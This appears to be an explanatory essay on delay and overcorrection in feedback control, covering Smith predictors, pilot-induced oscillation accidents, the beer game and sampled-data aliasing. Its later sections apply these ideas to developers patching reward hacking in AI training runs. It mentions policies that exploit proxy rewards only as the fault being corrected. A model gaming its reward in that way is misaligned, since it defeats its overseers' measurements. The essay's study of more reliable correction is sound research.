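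The MathWorks process lies between the first two of these cases, and the two controllers compared there are not equally robust. By calculation, the PI loop tolerates about 175 seconds of extra delay and the Smith predictor about 40. The predictor does respond much faster, but part of that speed comes from accepting a smaller margin.

### Predictions for errors that grow

The original scheme fails on a system whose error grows by itself, even with an exact model. Let $w(t)$ be the difference between the measured output and the delayed model output. The process and the model receive the same control actions, so no control action can change $w$. The best that the controller can do is to hold the sum of the delay-free prediction and $w$ at zero, which makes the prediction equal to $-w(t)$. The real output is the prediction from one dead time ago plus the present difference:

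$$y(t) = w(t) - w(t-T)$$

In a stable process, the effect of a passing disturbance on $w$ dies away, and $y$ goes to zero. In a tank, adding a barrel of water shifts $w$ by a constant amount, and $y$ still goes to zero. A steady leak makes $w$ change at a constant rate, and the level ends up off target by the leak rate times the dead time. If an error grows as $e^{at}$, the output is $(1 - e^{-aT})e^{at}$. With $aT = 0.5$, the controller removes 61% of the error, and the remaining 39% keeps growing at the original rate whatever the gain.

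The trouble comes from a model that has been running since the start on control actions alone. *Finite spectrum assignment*, a method that Manitius and Olbrot named in 1979, starts a fresh prediction from the latest measurement at every moment. For the growing error $x'(t) = a\,x(t) + u(t-T)$, the value one dead time ahead is

$$x(t+T) = e^{aT}x(t) + \int_{t-T}^{t} e^{a(t-\theta)}\,u(\theta)\,d\theta$$

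The first term is the present error after $T$ seconds of growth. The integral adds the effect of the control actions from the last $T$ seconds, which have not yet reached the process. If the controller sets $u(t) = -K\,x(t+T)$, then after the first dead time the error obeys $x' = (a-K)\,x$. It decays for any $K$ above $a$, however long the delay. The name refers to the finite number of modes the loop then has, as it would without the delay.

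Watanabe and Itō's modified Smith predictor achieves the same result by changing the delay-free model so that its growing part cancels that of the delayed model. For the equation above, this means multiplying the delay-free model by $e^{-aT}$. The predictor then also uses only the control inputs from the last dead time.

These methods work at delays beyond $1/a$, the limit for proportional control, because the engineer supplies the delay and the growth rate in advance. But they magnify measurement errors by at least $e^{aT}$, as Åström noted. This factor is 1.6 when $aT$ is 0.5 and 7.4 when $aT$ is 2.

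Small model errors can matter a great deal when a system's oscillations neither decay nor grow. *Time Domain Analysis of the Smith Predictor in Case of Parameter Uncertainties* (Hajdu and Insperger, 2013) studies one such system, a hanging pendulum with no friction. With an exact model, the original predictor worked for every positive setting of its two gains. When the model slightly overestimated the pendulum's stiffness, the predictor worked only in a tiny region of gains near zero. A slight underestimate did almost no harm. Friction would presumably reduce this sensitivity.

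Hajdu and Insperger also found an exception to the rule about growing errors. The original predictor can keep an inverted pendulum upright if its model is badly wrong, for instance if it describes a stiff hanging pendulum. The model then barely responds to the control actions, so its predictions are close to zero, which leaves an ordinary delayed controller. They note that this has little practical value.

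### Forecasting the response to a patch

These results concern industrial processes and pendulums, so they apply to proxy rewards only by analogy. A predictor for proxy correction would have to forecast how the policy will behave when a new patch takes effect, accounting for earlier patches that training has not yet absorbed.

Suppose an audit finds an exploit in 10% of outputs, and last week's patch should remove 8 percentage points once the policy has trained on it. Developers who respond to the full 10% correct for those 8 points twice, which is the bather's mistake. If they used a forecast, they would design the next patch for the remaining 2 points. If the exploit's share later settled at 5%, they would attribute the extra 3 points to a bad forecast or to something new, and act on that difference.

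The forecast could come from a trial policy. Before changing the reward in the main run, developers would train a copy of the current policy, or a smaller and cheaper one, against the candidate reward and audit what it does. This plays the part of the model without delay only if the trial finishes well before the patch would take effect in the main run. A short trial could also miss a later fall in the true reward. (The anticipation could instead go into the policy's own update, which would then allow for the reward model's next retraining.)

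If the analogy holds, developers should take more care over forecasting when a patch will take effect than how large its effect will be. A forecast that is wrong about how many training steps a patch needs would make a slow patch look like a failed one, and developers would add a second. Waiting longer before judging a patch, or responding to only part of the shortfall, would serve the same purpose as the filter in Smith's scheme. Since exploits can grow by themselves, developers should also restart the forecast from the latest audited behaviour each time. A forecast made at the start of the run and adjusted only for patches would drift away from the policy, as the original predictor drifts from an unstable process.

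The analogy is weakest when a patch leads the policy to a previously unseen exploit. A formula fitted to the share of known exploits doesn't account for new ones. A trial policy might find the new exploit because it also searches, but two training runs on the same reward may find different exploits.

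## Pilot-induced oscillation in the Gripen and the YF-22

Unlike the controllers in the tank and the chemical plant, which had fixed settings, a human pilot changes the correction gain from moment to moment, usually well. When this goes wrong, it can cause a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's efforts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging or make the swings grow.

Klyde, McRuer and Myers argue in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (1995) that pilot error seldom causes severe pilot-induced oscillations, despite the name. More often, normal piloting exposes a hidden weakness in the aircraft. Speakers at a NATO research workshop, summarized in AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), concluded that any such oscillation is a failure of the design process.

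### Three accidents

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen and the American YF-22 were fly-by-wire fighters. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends signals to a computer, which commands the actuators that move the control surfaces.

Saab lost its first Gripen during a landing approach in 1989. Klyde and colleagues list the event as an oscillation in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, but date it to 1990. According to AGARD, engineers had recognized before flight trials began that such a problem was possible, but nobody acted on the warning in time.

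On 25 April 1992, a YF-22 pilot returning to Edwards Air Force Base after a test flight made two low passes for a photo session. He climbed away from the first without trouble. On the second he used the afterburners, and when he raised the landing gear, the nose began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the crash destroyed the aircraft.

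The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) reports that the swings came about every 1.5 seconds, and that the horizontal tail, which controls pitch, moved about 20 degrees each way and had a top speed of 60 degrees per second. A full cycle of that size takes 1.33 seconds at top speed, so the tail was moving as fast as it could most of the time.

The pilot at first suspected a failure, but investigators found none. Raising the gear had switched the computer to a setting that made the aircraft respond much more strongly to the stick. Engineers had designed this setting for high altitude, with thrust vectoring (swivelling engine nozzles) switched on. The test procedures required the team to switch vectoring off near the ground, but they had left it on. Small stick movements were then enough to make the tail surfaces move at close to their top speed.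 Pilots later tried to recreate the accident in simulators but could not.

The second Gripen crashed in 1993 during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled sharply back to level flight to accelerate in front of the crowd. The control surfaces reached the limit of their travel and, shortly afterwards, their maximum speed. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick, which demanded still more of the surfaces. The automatic stabilization relied on the same surfaces, so it stopped being effective. Later analysis found that the delay between the stick and the pitch response had risen from under 0.1 seconds to around 0.8 seconds. The nose pitched up steeply and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody in the crowd was hurt.

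### The crossover model

Klyde and colleagues describe a pilot who is concentrating fully and reacting to errors as they appear. In their example the task is to hold a bank angle. The aircraft takes a moment to build up its roll after the stick moves, and a trained pilot learns to anticipate by about the right amount to cancel this lag. The aircraft then rolls at a rate proportional to the error the pilot saw a little earlier. If $x$ is the error in bank angle,

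$$x'(t) = -\omega_c\,x(t-\tau)$$

This is the crossover model. The effective delay $\tau$ combines the pilot's reaction time with the small lags of muscles, computers and actuators. The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ is the pilot's gain multiplied by the aircraft's. Pilots adjust to the aircraft they fly, so the model holds near $\omega_c$ for many different aircraft.

The equation is the tank's, so the tank's limit applies and $\omega_c\tau$ must stay below $\pi/2$. For two values of the total delay, the arithmetic gives:

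| | Total delay 0.3 s | Total delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stable crossover frequency | 5.2 rad/s | 3.1 rad/s |
| Length of one swing at the limit | 1.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Crossover frequency with a 30-degree phase margin | 3.5 rad/s | 2.1 rad/s |
| Extra delay tolerated at that setting | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |

The National Research Council's *Criteria for Assessing Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Potential* (1997) gives a limit of 5.25 radians per second for an ideal aircraft that adds no lag. The left-hand column therefore shows roughly the best a person can do. The right-hand column would be the same pilot in an aircraft that adds 0.2 seconds of lag.

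Klyde and colleagues give 20 to 40 degrees as the typical phase margin of a pilot working at full attention. At 30 degrees, either the delay or the gain can rise by half before the loop becomes unstable. Measurements cited by the National Research Council also show a typical gain margin of about 1.5 in demanding tracking tasks. Pilots have no instrument that displays this thin margin.

A pilot who has settled at 3.5 radians per second in the faster aircraft would immediately exceed the limit if the delay rose to 0.5 seconds. Pilots adapt to such changes, but Klyde and colleagues report that they first keep their old habits for anywhere from one or two reaction times to many seconds. As a rough illustration, for a pilot with 0.3 seconds of delay in the second Gripen, the limit would have fallen from about 3.9 to 1.4 radians per second, and the event lasted less than six seconds.

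A sudden change in the aircraft's gain, like the one caused by the YF-22's change of setting, can eliminate the pilot's gain margin just as quickly. Many fly-by-wire aircraft respond gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more steeply to large ones. In an example from the National Research Council, the response becomes three times as steep beyond a certain stick position. A pilot with a gain margin of 1.5 loses all of it by moving the stick a third farther from center than that position.

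The Council also reports a flight test in which engineers added delay to a helicopter's controls. The pilot had to hold a hover beside a vehicle that moved 100 metres in 20 seconds. The helicopter showed no tendency to pilot-induced oscillation with its own delay of 0.09 seconds, but a very clear tendency with another 0.1 seconds, and the pilot's handling rating worsened from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale. The helicopter's movements may also have shaken the pilot's arm and so moved the stick, which the Council thinks could have mattered more than the delay.

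Once an oscillation is under way, the pilot may stop responding to each error and instead move the stick in rhythm with the aircraft, which Klyde and colleagues call synchronous behaviour. People can recognize a regular rhythm and reproduce it with no lag at up to about three cycles per second. When the pilot does this, reaction time no longer adds delay to the loop, and the aircraft alone determines the frequency. In the YF-22, the pitch angle lagged the tail's movement by about half a cycle, so a pilot who moved the stick in time with the nose would have reinforced the oscillation while appearing to oppose it.

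### Control surfaces at top speed

AGARD notes that all the catastrophic cases its speakers reviewed involved rate limiting, which occurs when the pilot or the computer commands a control surface to move faster than its actuator can move it. The surface then moves at its top speed and falls behind the command.

Klyde and colleagues simulated an actuator with a normal lag of 0.05 seconds and a top speed of 40 degrees per second. They fed it a smooth repeating command at 5 radians per second and varied only the size:

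| Size of the command | Highest speed demanded | Lag of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees each way | 25 degrees per second | 0.05 s |
| 9 degrees each way | 45 degrees per second | About 0.05 s |
| 15 degrees each way | 75 degrees per second | 0.15 s |

The 9-degree command briefly exceeds the limit, but the surface soon catches up. With the 15-degree command, the surface never catches up and moves back and forth at full speed. Klyde and Mitchell's *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations* gives the tripled lag in the last row.

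The lag arises because the surface cannot turn round when the command does. It is still behind, so it keeps going until the returning command meets it. Moving at top speed $V$, the surface gets $\pi V/2\omega$ from its centre position in a quarter of a cycle. If the command has size $A$, it has by then fallen back from $A$ to $A\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the phase lag. Setting the two equal gives

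$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\pi V}{2A\omega}$$

This holds when the limiter runs at full speed throughout the cycle and there is no other lag. With the numbers above, $\varphi$ is 33 degrees for a 15-degree command, 51 degrees for 20 and 65 degrees for 30. A pilot who makes larger commands because the aircraft seems slow to respond therefore increases the lag.

The change is also hard to notice. In some older aircraft the stick became stiff when an actuator reached its limit, but in a fly-by-wire aircraft the pilot may feel nothing. The National Research Council describes a sudden switch from almost no lag to a large one, which can make a stable loop oscillate immediately. Its calculation with the crossover model suggests that this happens only if the pilot is already working at very high gain, with a phase margin below 20 degrees. But rate limiting also limits how large the oscillation can grow,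 because the surface moves less than the pilot commands.

Flight tests in 1997 showed that an aircraft's own stability strongly affects whether a limit on its tail's speed leads to oscillation. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School used a plane whose computer could imitate other aircraft, and lowered the top speed of the simulated tail in steps from 157 to 10 degrees per second. One version was stable by itself, and none of the three pilots reported an oscillation in it even at the lowest limit. Another handled the same way, but only because automatic control held a very unstable airframe steady. In that version, every reduction in the tail's speed led to at least one growing oscillation. With the limit at 20 degrees per second, one run began to oscillate after about three seconds, and the safety pilot took over at about 15 seconds. The unstable airframe's errors grew by themselves,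 which left little time for a late correction.

Klyde and Mitchell caution that rate limiting sometimes results from the oscillation rather than causing it. If an aircraft already has too much delay, the growing swings will eventually drive its control surfaces to their rate limits.

### The National Research Council's categories

The Council sorts pilot-induced oscillations by what happens to the aircraft and pilot during the event. The examples here follow the classifications of Klyde and colleagues.

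| Category | What governs the oscillation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The aircraft responds roughly in proportion to the stick, and neither aircraft nor pilot changes behaviour. The usual causes are too much delay or gain. | F/A-18A carrier landing, 1981 |
| II | Control surfaces reach the limits of their speed or travel. | X-15 landing, 1959 |
| III | The aircraft or the pilot switches abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. | YF-22, 1992 |

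Both Gripen accidents have been placed between Categories II and III. The category affects how well engineers can predict an oscillation. The National Research Council found several useful tests for Category I but no general ones for Categories II and III.

The X-15, an American rocket plane, shows what the Category I tests can miss. On its first flight, an unpowered glide, the nose began to oscillate severely just before landing. Klyde and Mitchell found that the aircraft passed all the standard tests. A linear analysis with a synchronous pilot predicted a possible oscillation at 5.3 radians per second, but the real one was at 3.3. When they accounted for the tail's maximum speed of 15 degrees per second, they found that commands of 9 degrees or more made the aircraft clearly prone to oscillation.

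### Practice

Pilots can learn to avoid some oscillations. Saab's tests of an earlier fighter, the J-35, produced 15 incidents in 1960, and in 7 of them the pilot was flying the aircraft for the first time. The National Research Council treats the first-flight incidents as a normal part of learning, in which the pilot's gain is briefly too high, and says practice cures the problem. The figures fit that account, but they would be stronger evidence if they included the number of first flights without an incident.

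Practice helps less when the delay is excessive. The Council says that these oscillations do not disappear with familiarity and can affect even the best pilots during a demanding task. Smooth flights by skilled pilots are also weak evidence that an aircraft is safe. None of the first five test pilots of the Boeing 777 had difficulty landing it, but on the 35th landing the nose pitched up and down repeatedly after touchdown.

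### Less gain, less delay, or letting go

To stop these oscillations, engineers have often reduced the aircraft's gain. In 1995 an Airbus A320 approaching Washington rolled about 15 degrees from side to side for 30 seconds while its captain moved the stick rapidly, mostly as far as it would go. About ten similar incidents had already occurred, and Airbus had a software change that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements, but the airline, Northwest, had not installed it. Operators reported no further problems after the change became mandatory.

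Lowering an aircraft's gain is a limited safeguard because the pilot can compensate by raising their own. Klyde and colleagues found that when an aircraft's sensitivity changes, pilots in demanding tasks adjust their gain to keep the crossover frequency about the same. A lower aircraft gain still helps in the seconds before the pilot adapts. Shortening the delay is more dependable because it raises the stability limit. After a C-17 military transport oscillated in roll on a test approach in 1993, engineers reduced the gain and also removed unnecessary filters that had added lag.

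Rate limits need a different remedy. For the Gripen, Saab developed software that makes the control surface reverse almost as soon as the command does, even if the surface has not caught up. A German method reduces the command until the actuator can follow it without extra lag. Klyde and Mitchell report successful flight tests of both, though Saab's software adds a little delay. A US Navy filter with the same purpose was sensitive to noise and tended to drift off centre.

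The pilot's simplest remedy is to let go of the stick. This reduces the pilot's gain to zero, and a stable aircraft then settles by itself. Letting go does not work if the aircraft is unstable without active control, and it requires altitude that the pilot may not have. The YF-22 was 40 feet above the ground when its oscillation began.

### Urgency and gain

Pilots correct harder in the same conditions that make letting go of the controls dangerous. The National Research Council names stress as a common cause of excessive gain, whether from an outside threat or a demanding task such as aerial refuelling.

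The US Navy tested an F-14 with a backup control system that cut the maximum speed at which the tail surfaces could move from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The crew had to fly a probe into a small basket trailing behind a tanker. They approached in careful stages, and the aircraft handled very well to within about five feet of the basket. As the probe made contact, the aircraft began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. A later flight ended in a similar way, and its instruments showed that the pilot's stick movements became three times as large in the last seconds before contact, when he stopped holding position on the tanker to within feet and began aiming at the basket to within inches.

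The gradual approach had tested the aircraft only at low gain, so it gave no warning. In a simulator study, by contrast, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft from the 1997 tests with its tail movement limited to 20 degrees per second, and six went into a growing oscillation. The seventh flew it twice without one, and Klyde and Mitchell report that he had controlled it with the lowest bandwidth.

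Urgency leads human correctors to raise the gain when the margin is smallest. In the F-14, larger stick movements strengthened the correction but also delayed it because of the rate limit. Developers who find a harmful exploit spreading shortly before a release may face similar pressure to apply a drastic patch, and then a second one before the first has taken effect. If they react as pilots do, it would be safer for them to decide before an emergency how large a patch to make and how long to wait after it.

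## The beer game and orders already on the way

Like pilots, managers who order stock overcorrect, even though they have days or weeks to correct an error rather than fractions of a second, and can look up what they have already ordered. The standard demonstration is the beer game, a role-play that MIT developed to teach management students about delay and feedback.

### Four positions and one change in demand

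A team consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. The factory's order starts a new batch of beer. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two weeks to come back, so most players wait at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks.

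Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. Each player starts with 12 cases. The public buys 4 cases a week at first, then 8 a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

### Sterman's experiment

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman (1987) analysed games played by MIT students and business executives. He collected records from 48 games over four years and discarded those with substantial bookkeeping errors, which left 11 teams and 44 players. Teams with larger swings made slightly more of these errors, so the sample slightly favours better players.

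The average team's costs were $2,028. As a benchmark, Sterman simulated a team that followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and had no more information than the players. Its costs were $204.

All the teams produced large swings. Stocks ran out, players raised their orders, the beer arrived in a glut, and orders collapsed. A full swing took 21 weeks on average. The averages for orders were:

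| | Highest weekly order | Week of highest order | Variance of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 72 |

The increase in the last column is the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more the further they are from the final customer. The public's demand rose by 4 cases a week, and the factory's orders rose by 28.

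Sterman then asked the players to sketch what the public had bought. Most drew a large swing, with demand rising to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then falling to 12 or fewer. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble.

### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players order what they expect to sell, plus a correction for any shortage of stock:

$$O_t = \max\!\big(0,\; \hat D_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta P_t)\big)$$

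$O_t$ is this week's order and $\hat D_t$ is expected demand. $S_t$ is the stock, which is negative when the player owes beer. $P_t$ is the supply line, meaning beer that the player has ordered but not yet received. Sterman fitted the remaining quantities to each player's orders, and found the best values by simulation:

| | Meaning | Average player | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | How far the latest sales move the forecast $\hat D_t$ (0 means not at all) | 0.36 | 0 |
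| $\alpha$ | Share of the gap that the player orders each week | 0.26 | 1 |
| $S'$ | Target for stock plus the counted part of the supply line | 17 | 28 (factory 20) |
| $\beta$ | Share of the supply line that the player counts | 0.34 | 1 |

Here $\alpha$ is the correction gain, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the supply line (cases ordered but not yet received) that a player counts. A player with $\beta = 0$ ignores orders until they arrive. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in orders. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line, and this underweighting is Sterman's main explanation for the swings.

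Suppose a single manager waits three weeks for each order and sells 4 cases a week. The manager wants 12 cases in stock, which requires 8 on the way, and orders the full amount of any gap ($\alpha = 1$). An accident then destroys 8 cases.

| Week | Stock, counting all orders | New order | Stock, counting none | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
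| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 0 |

A manager who gives full weight to orders already on the way replaces the lost beer once and waits, while one who gives them no weight replaces it three times. In the second case, the stock then runs down to 4 again by week 13, and the same swing repeats every 11 weeks.

A lower gain would also have stopped this. With $\beta = 0$, the example is the tank equation in weekly steps, and it is stable if the manager orders less than about 62% of the gap each week. If the manager ignored the supply line and ordered 26% of the gap, the same fraction as Sterman's average player, the system would be stable with a fixed delay of up to six weeks and unstable at seven. In the beer game, a large order can empty the supplier's stock, which lengthens the delay, much as a large stick movement did in the aircraft with rate-limited controls.

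Two of Sterman's factories show the difference. The player at the Grizzly factory had $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0$, which means ignoring the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the player's orders rose to 50, and the factory's stock later reached 69. The player at the Suds factory had $\alpha = 0.35$ and counted the whole supply line. The distributor there was more erratic and ordered up to 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by only 85% as much as the distributor's.

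### Amplification from sensible forecasting

Sterman's players did not know how much beer customers would buy. A manager in that position has to forecast demand, and forecasting amplifies swings in orders even when the manager accounts for every order already on the way.

Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last $p$ weeks. Beer takes $L$ weeks to arrive, so the retailer keeps enough in stock and on the way to cover $L$ weeks of forecast demand. Each week's order replaces the last week's sales, $D_{t-1}$, and adds any change in the target:

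$$O_t = D_{t-1} + \frac{L}{p}\,\big(D_{t-1} - D_{t-1-p}\big)$$

If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) gives this as a lower bound, because a retailer who also keeps revising a safety stock adds more variance. With a four-week delay and an eight-week average, the variance of orders is at least two and a half times that of demand.

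This retailer responds to a lasting change differently from Sterman's players. If demand steps up from 4 cases a week to 8, the retailer orders 10 a week for eight weeks and 8 a week after that. The 16 extra cases fill the supply line, which has to be larger when sales are higher. Orders overshoot once and never fall below the new demand. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, likewise attributes amplification and lag to the physical structure of stocks and delays, but says that oscillation is avoidable and comes from how people decide.

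### Known demand, then constant demand

To separate the two causes, experimenters have to remove the need to forecast. For *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told 44 business students that the public would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this on the board throughout the game. The game already excludes the other usual reasons for amplification, such as bulk discounts, price promotions and competition for scarce supplies. In theory, players should simply pass on the orders they receive.

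The bullwhip effect and the underweighting of the supply line both persisted when players knew the pattern of demand, so neither requires that pattern to be unknown. In 82% of comparisons, orders varied more at one position than at the position below it. All 44 players gave less weight to the supply line than to stock, on average about an eighth as much. In an informal repeat with 16 logistics professionals, the swings were smaller, but 15 of the 16 had the same bias.

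Croson and Donohue then gave another 44 students a live display of everyone's stock. The variance of orders fell by 51% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Of the 44 students, 42 still gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received, so the display probably helped mainly by letting upstream players anticipate their customers' orders.

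In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2012), Croson, Donohue and colleagues kept demand in the beer game constant. Customers bought 4 cases every week, and every player saw this on screen and passed a quiz on it. The game started in balance, so a team could minimize its costs if every player ordered 4 cases every week. None of the ten teams in the basic version stayed close to that. On one team, a wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week.

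The experiment had three other versions. In one, the experimenters publicly explained the best ordering rule, including the need to count outstanding orders. In another, they also replaced three of the four players with programs that followed the rule. In the last, they gave no explanation but started everyone with 12 spare cases. These are the median results without the most extreme teams or players:

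| Version | Standard deviation of orders | Share of gap ordered ($\alpha$) | Share of supply line counted ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Rule explained | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rule explained, automated partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Spare stock | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

(The figure of 1.7 covers only the human players. The fair comparison is with retailers in the basic version, who also faced steady demand and had a median of 3.9.)

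All three changes reduced the swings, and the spare stock cut the median team cost from $9,151 to $1,890. None produced a statistically significant increase in $\beta$. Players seem to have corrected more gently instead, but the evidence for that is only marginally significant. In a simulation of the game by Croson and colleagues, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.47 to 0.28 with everything else unchanged reduced the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10.

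Demand was constant, so forecasting can't have caused these swings. Unpredictable teammates can't explain the underweighting either, because it persisted with automated partners. Neither fact explains why players upset a balanced system in the first place. In the basic version, 72% of players ordered something other than 4 cases, usually more, before anything had gone wrong. Several said they wanted a buffer in case their teammates made mistakes. But 69% also ordered something other than 4 cases when their partners were automated, so distrust is at most part of the reason.

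### Language models as players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four positions. In their best arrangement, average costs over 30 games were up to 80% below those of student teams. That arrangement included tuned prompts, order limits and shared data, so the savings can't be attributed only to how well the models handle delay. Many older models, playing without shared data, had costs about ten times those of the students.

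Even when average costs were low, the models' orders could vary widely between runs with the same public demand. The differences grew over time and with each step up the supply chain. Combining several sampled answers did not remove the problem, so it was more than random noise in single replies. A fixed budget helped because it stopped a model that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain made the models even more reliable.

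Low cost alone does not show that a model accounts for orders already on the way, since a gentler correction also lowers cost. Experimenters also cannot safely use such models in place of people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested models such as GPT-4 on nine operations experiments, including Croson and Donohue's. The models often reproduced the direction of the human effects but frequently missed how widely people's decisions vary.

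### Counting patches in progress

A patch is in progress when developers have issued it but evaluations do not yet show its effect. It is like beer that has been ordered but has not arrived, and developers who don't account for it will patch the same fault again.

Suppose a patch takes three evaluations to show its effect, and the policy uses an exploit in 12% of its outputs. The developers add 400 human comparisons to the reward model's training data, which is the right number. The next two evaluations still show 12%, and the developers add another 400 each time. By the time the first batch takes effect, they have added 1,200 comparisons, three times as many as they needed.

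The harm from a surplus patch depends on its kind. Duplicating a test that already blocks an exploit does little more than waste effort. Penalties and comparisons can add up, however, and too many may teach the policy to avoid legitimate behaviour that resembles the exploit. A surplus penalty also stays in the reward until somebody notices and removes it, whereas surplus beer is eventually sold.

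A list of pending patches may not be enough to prevent this. Sterman's players wrote down every order they placed, and some of Croson and colleagues' players had instructions to count outstanding orders, but both groups still largely ignored the orders already on the way. A team could instead build the subtraction into its procedure with a forecast like the Smith predictor's, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

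Developers could also fail to account for pending patches because they never knew about them. Sterman thought real firms were more likely to respond to a shortage without knowing how competitors were responding to it than to forget their own orders. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if one group changes the reward model and another changes the training environment in response to the same audit.

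These experiments studied people managing stock, not developers repairing a reward, so they provide no direct evidence that AI teams patch the same fault twice for this reason. A dated log of patches and evaluations could test this explanation. If developers take pending patches into account, they should issue smaller new patches when more are pending and the measured exploit rate is the same. Croson and Donohue tested their players' orders in much the same way.

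Such a log would also help developers explain a fault that keeps returning. Sterman's players blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. Developers might similarly blame the policy when their own corrections are at fault, although sometimes the policy will have found a new exploit.

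## Inspecting a training run at intervals or on a trigger

Developers tend to see a training run at intervals, as players of the beer game saw their stock once a week. Suppose a run lasts 6,000 training steps, each of which updates the policy once, and developers evaluate the policy every 300 steps, for a total of 20 evaluations. Between evaluations, the developers learn nothing new and their latest patch stays in force. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same 300-step interval to measure a small language model.

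### Half an interval of extra delay

Engineers call this sampled-data control. The controller measures the error at set times, works out a correction and holds it constant until the next measurement. Just after an evaluation, the correction rests on fresh information. Just before the next one, it rests on information that is 300 steps old. Its average age is 150 steps, and Mirkin, in *Control Theory*, gives the matching rule of thumb: sampling at an interval $h$ acts roughly like an added delay of $h/2$. An exploit that appears at a random moment also waits 150 steps on average for the next evaluation. (These are the same 150 steps, so they count only once towards the correction delay.)

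The water tank provides a check on the rule. If each held correction removes a share $g$ of the measured error per interval, and a patch takes $m$ intervals to begin acting, the error at successive evaluations follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - g\,x_{k-m}$$

The largest stable values of $g$ are:

| Dead time of a patch | Limit by the half-interval rule | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 314% | 200% |
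| 300 steps | 105% | 100% |
| 600 steps | 63% | 62% |

The rule works well when patches have some dead time but is much too loose when they have none. The limit in the last row is the same as the one for the stock manager who waits three weeks for an order.

An exploit that doubles every 100 steps grows eightfold in the 300 steps between evaluations. Even if patches take effect immediately, the correction loop is stable only when the gain is between 1 and 1.29 times the exploit's growth rate. If there is a dead time of one evaluation interval, no gain stabilizes the loop.

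Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, in *Computer Control*, simulate the arm of a disk drive. Their controller worked well with a short sampling interval, but the loop became unstable when the interval was nearly five times as long. A controller they designed for the long interval brought the arm to its target in two samples. Developers who evaluate less often would likewise need to readjust the strength of their patches.

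### A fast cycle that looks like slow drift

Suppose the share of outputs that use an exploit oscillates between 2% and 10% with a period of 320 steps. Developers who correct only at evaluations are unlikely to cause a cycle this fast. An automatic penalty inside the training loop could cause it if the penalty acted with a delay of 80 steps, because a feedback loop at its stability limit oscillates with a period of four times its delay. A training set that repeats every 320 steps might also cause it.

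Each evaluation comes 300 steps after the last, which is one sixteenth of a cycle short of a full swing. The developers therefore see the cycle at a slightly earlier point each time, and need 16 evaluations to get back to where they started:

$$\frac{1}{300} - \frac{1}{320} = \frac{1}{4800}$$

If the first reading, at step 0, falls on a peak, the readings are:

| Training step | 0 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
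|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the exploit | 10% | 9.7% | 8.8% | 6% | 3.2% | 2% |

The exploit's share has returned to 10% seven times, but the readings make it look as if the exploit is slowly disappearing. After step 2,400 the readings climb again, and the developers will probably blame whatever they changed around then.

This is aliasing, in which a fast cycle looks like a slow one because the measurements are too far apart. Avoiding it requires more than two measurements per cycle. Wittenmark and colleagues credit Claude Shannon with proving that a signal can be recovered completely from measurements this frequent, provided it contains no faster cycles. A 320-step cycle would need an evaluation at least every 159 steps, and evaluations every 300 steps can be used to track only cycles longer than 600 steps.

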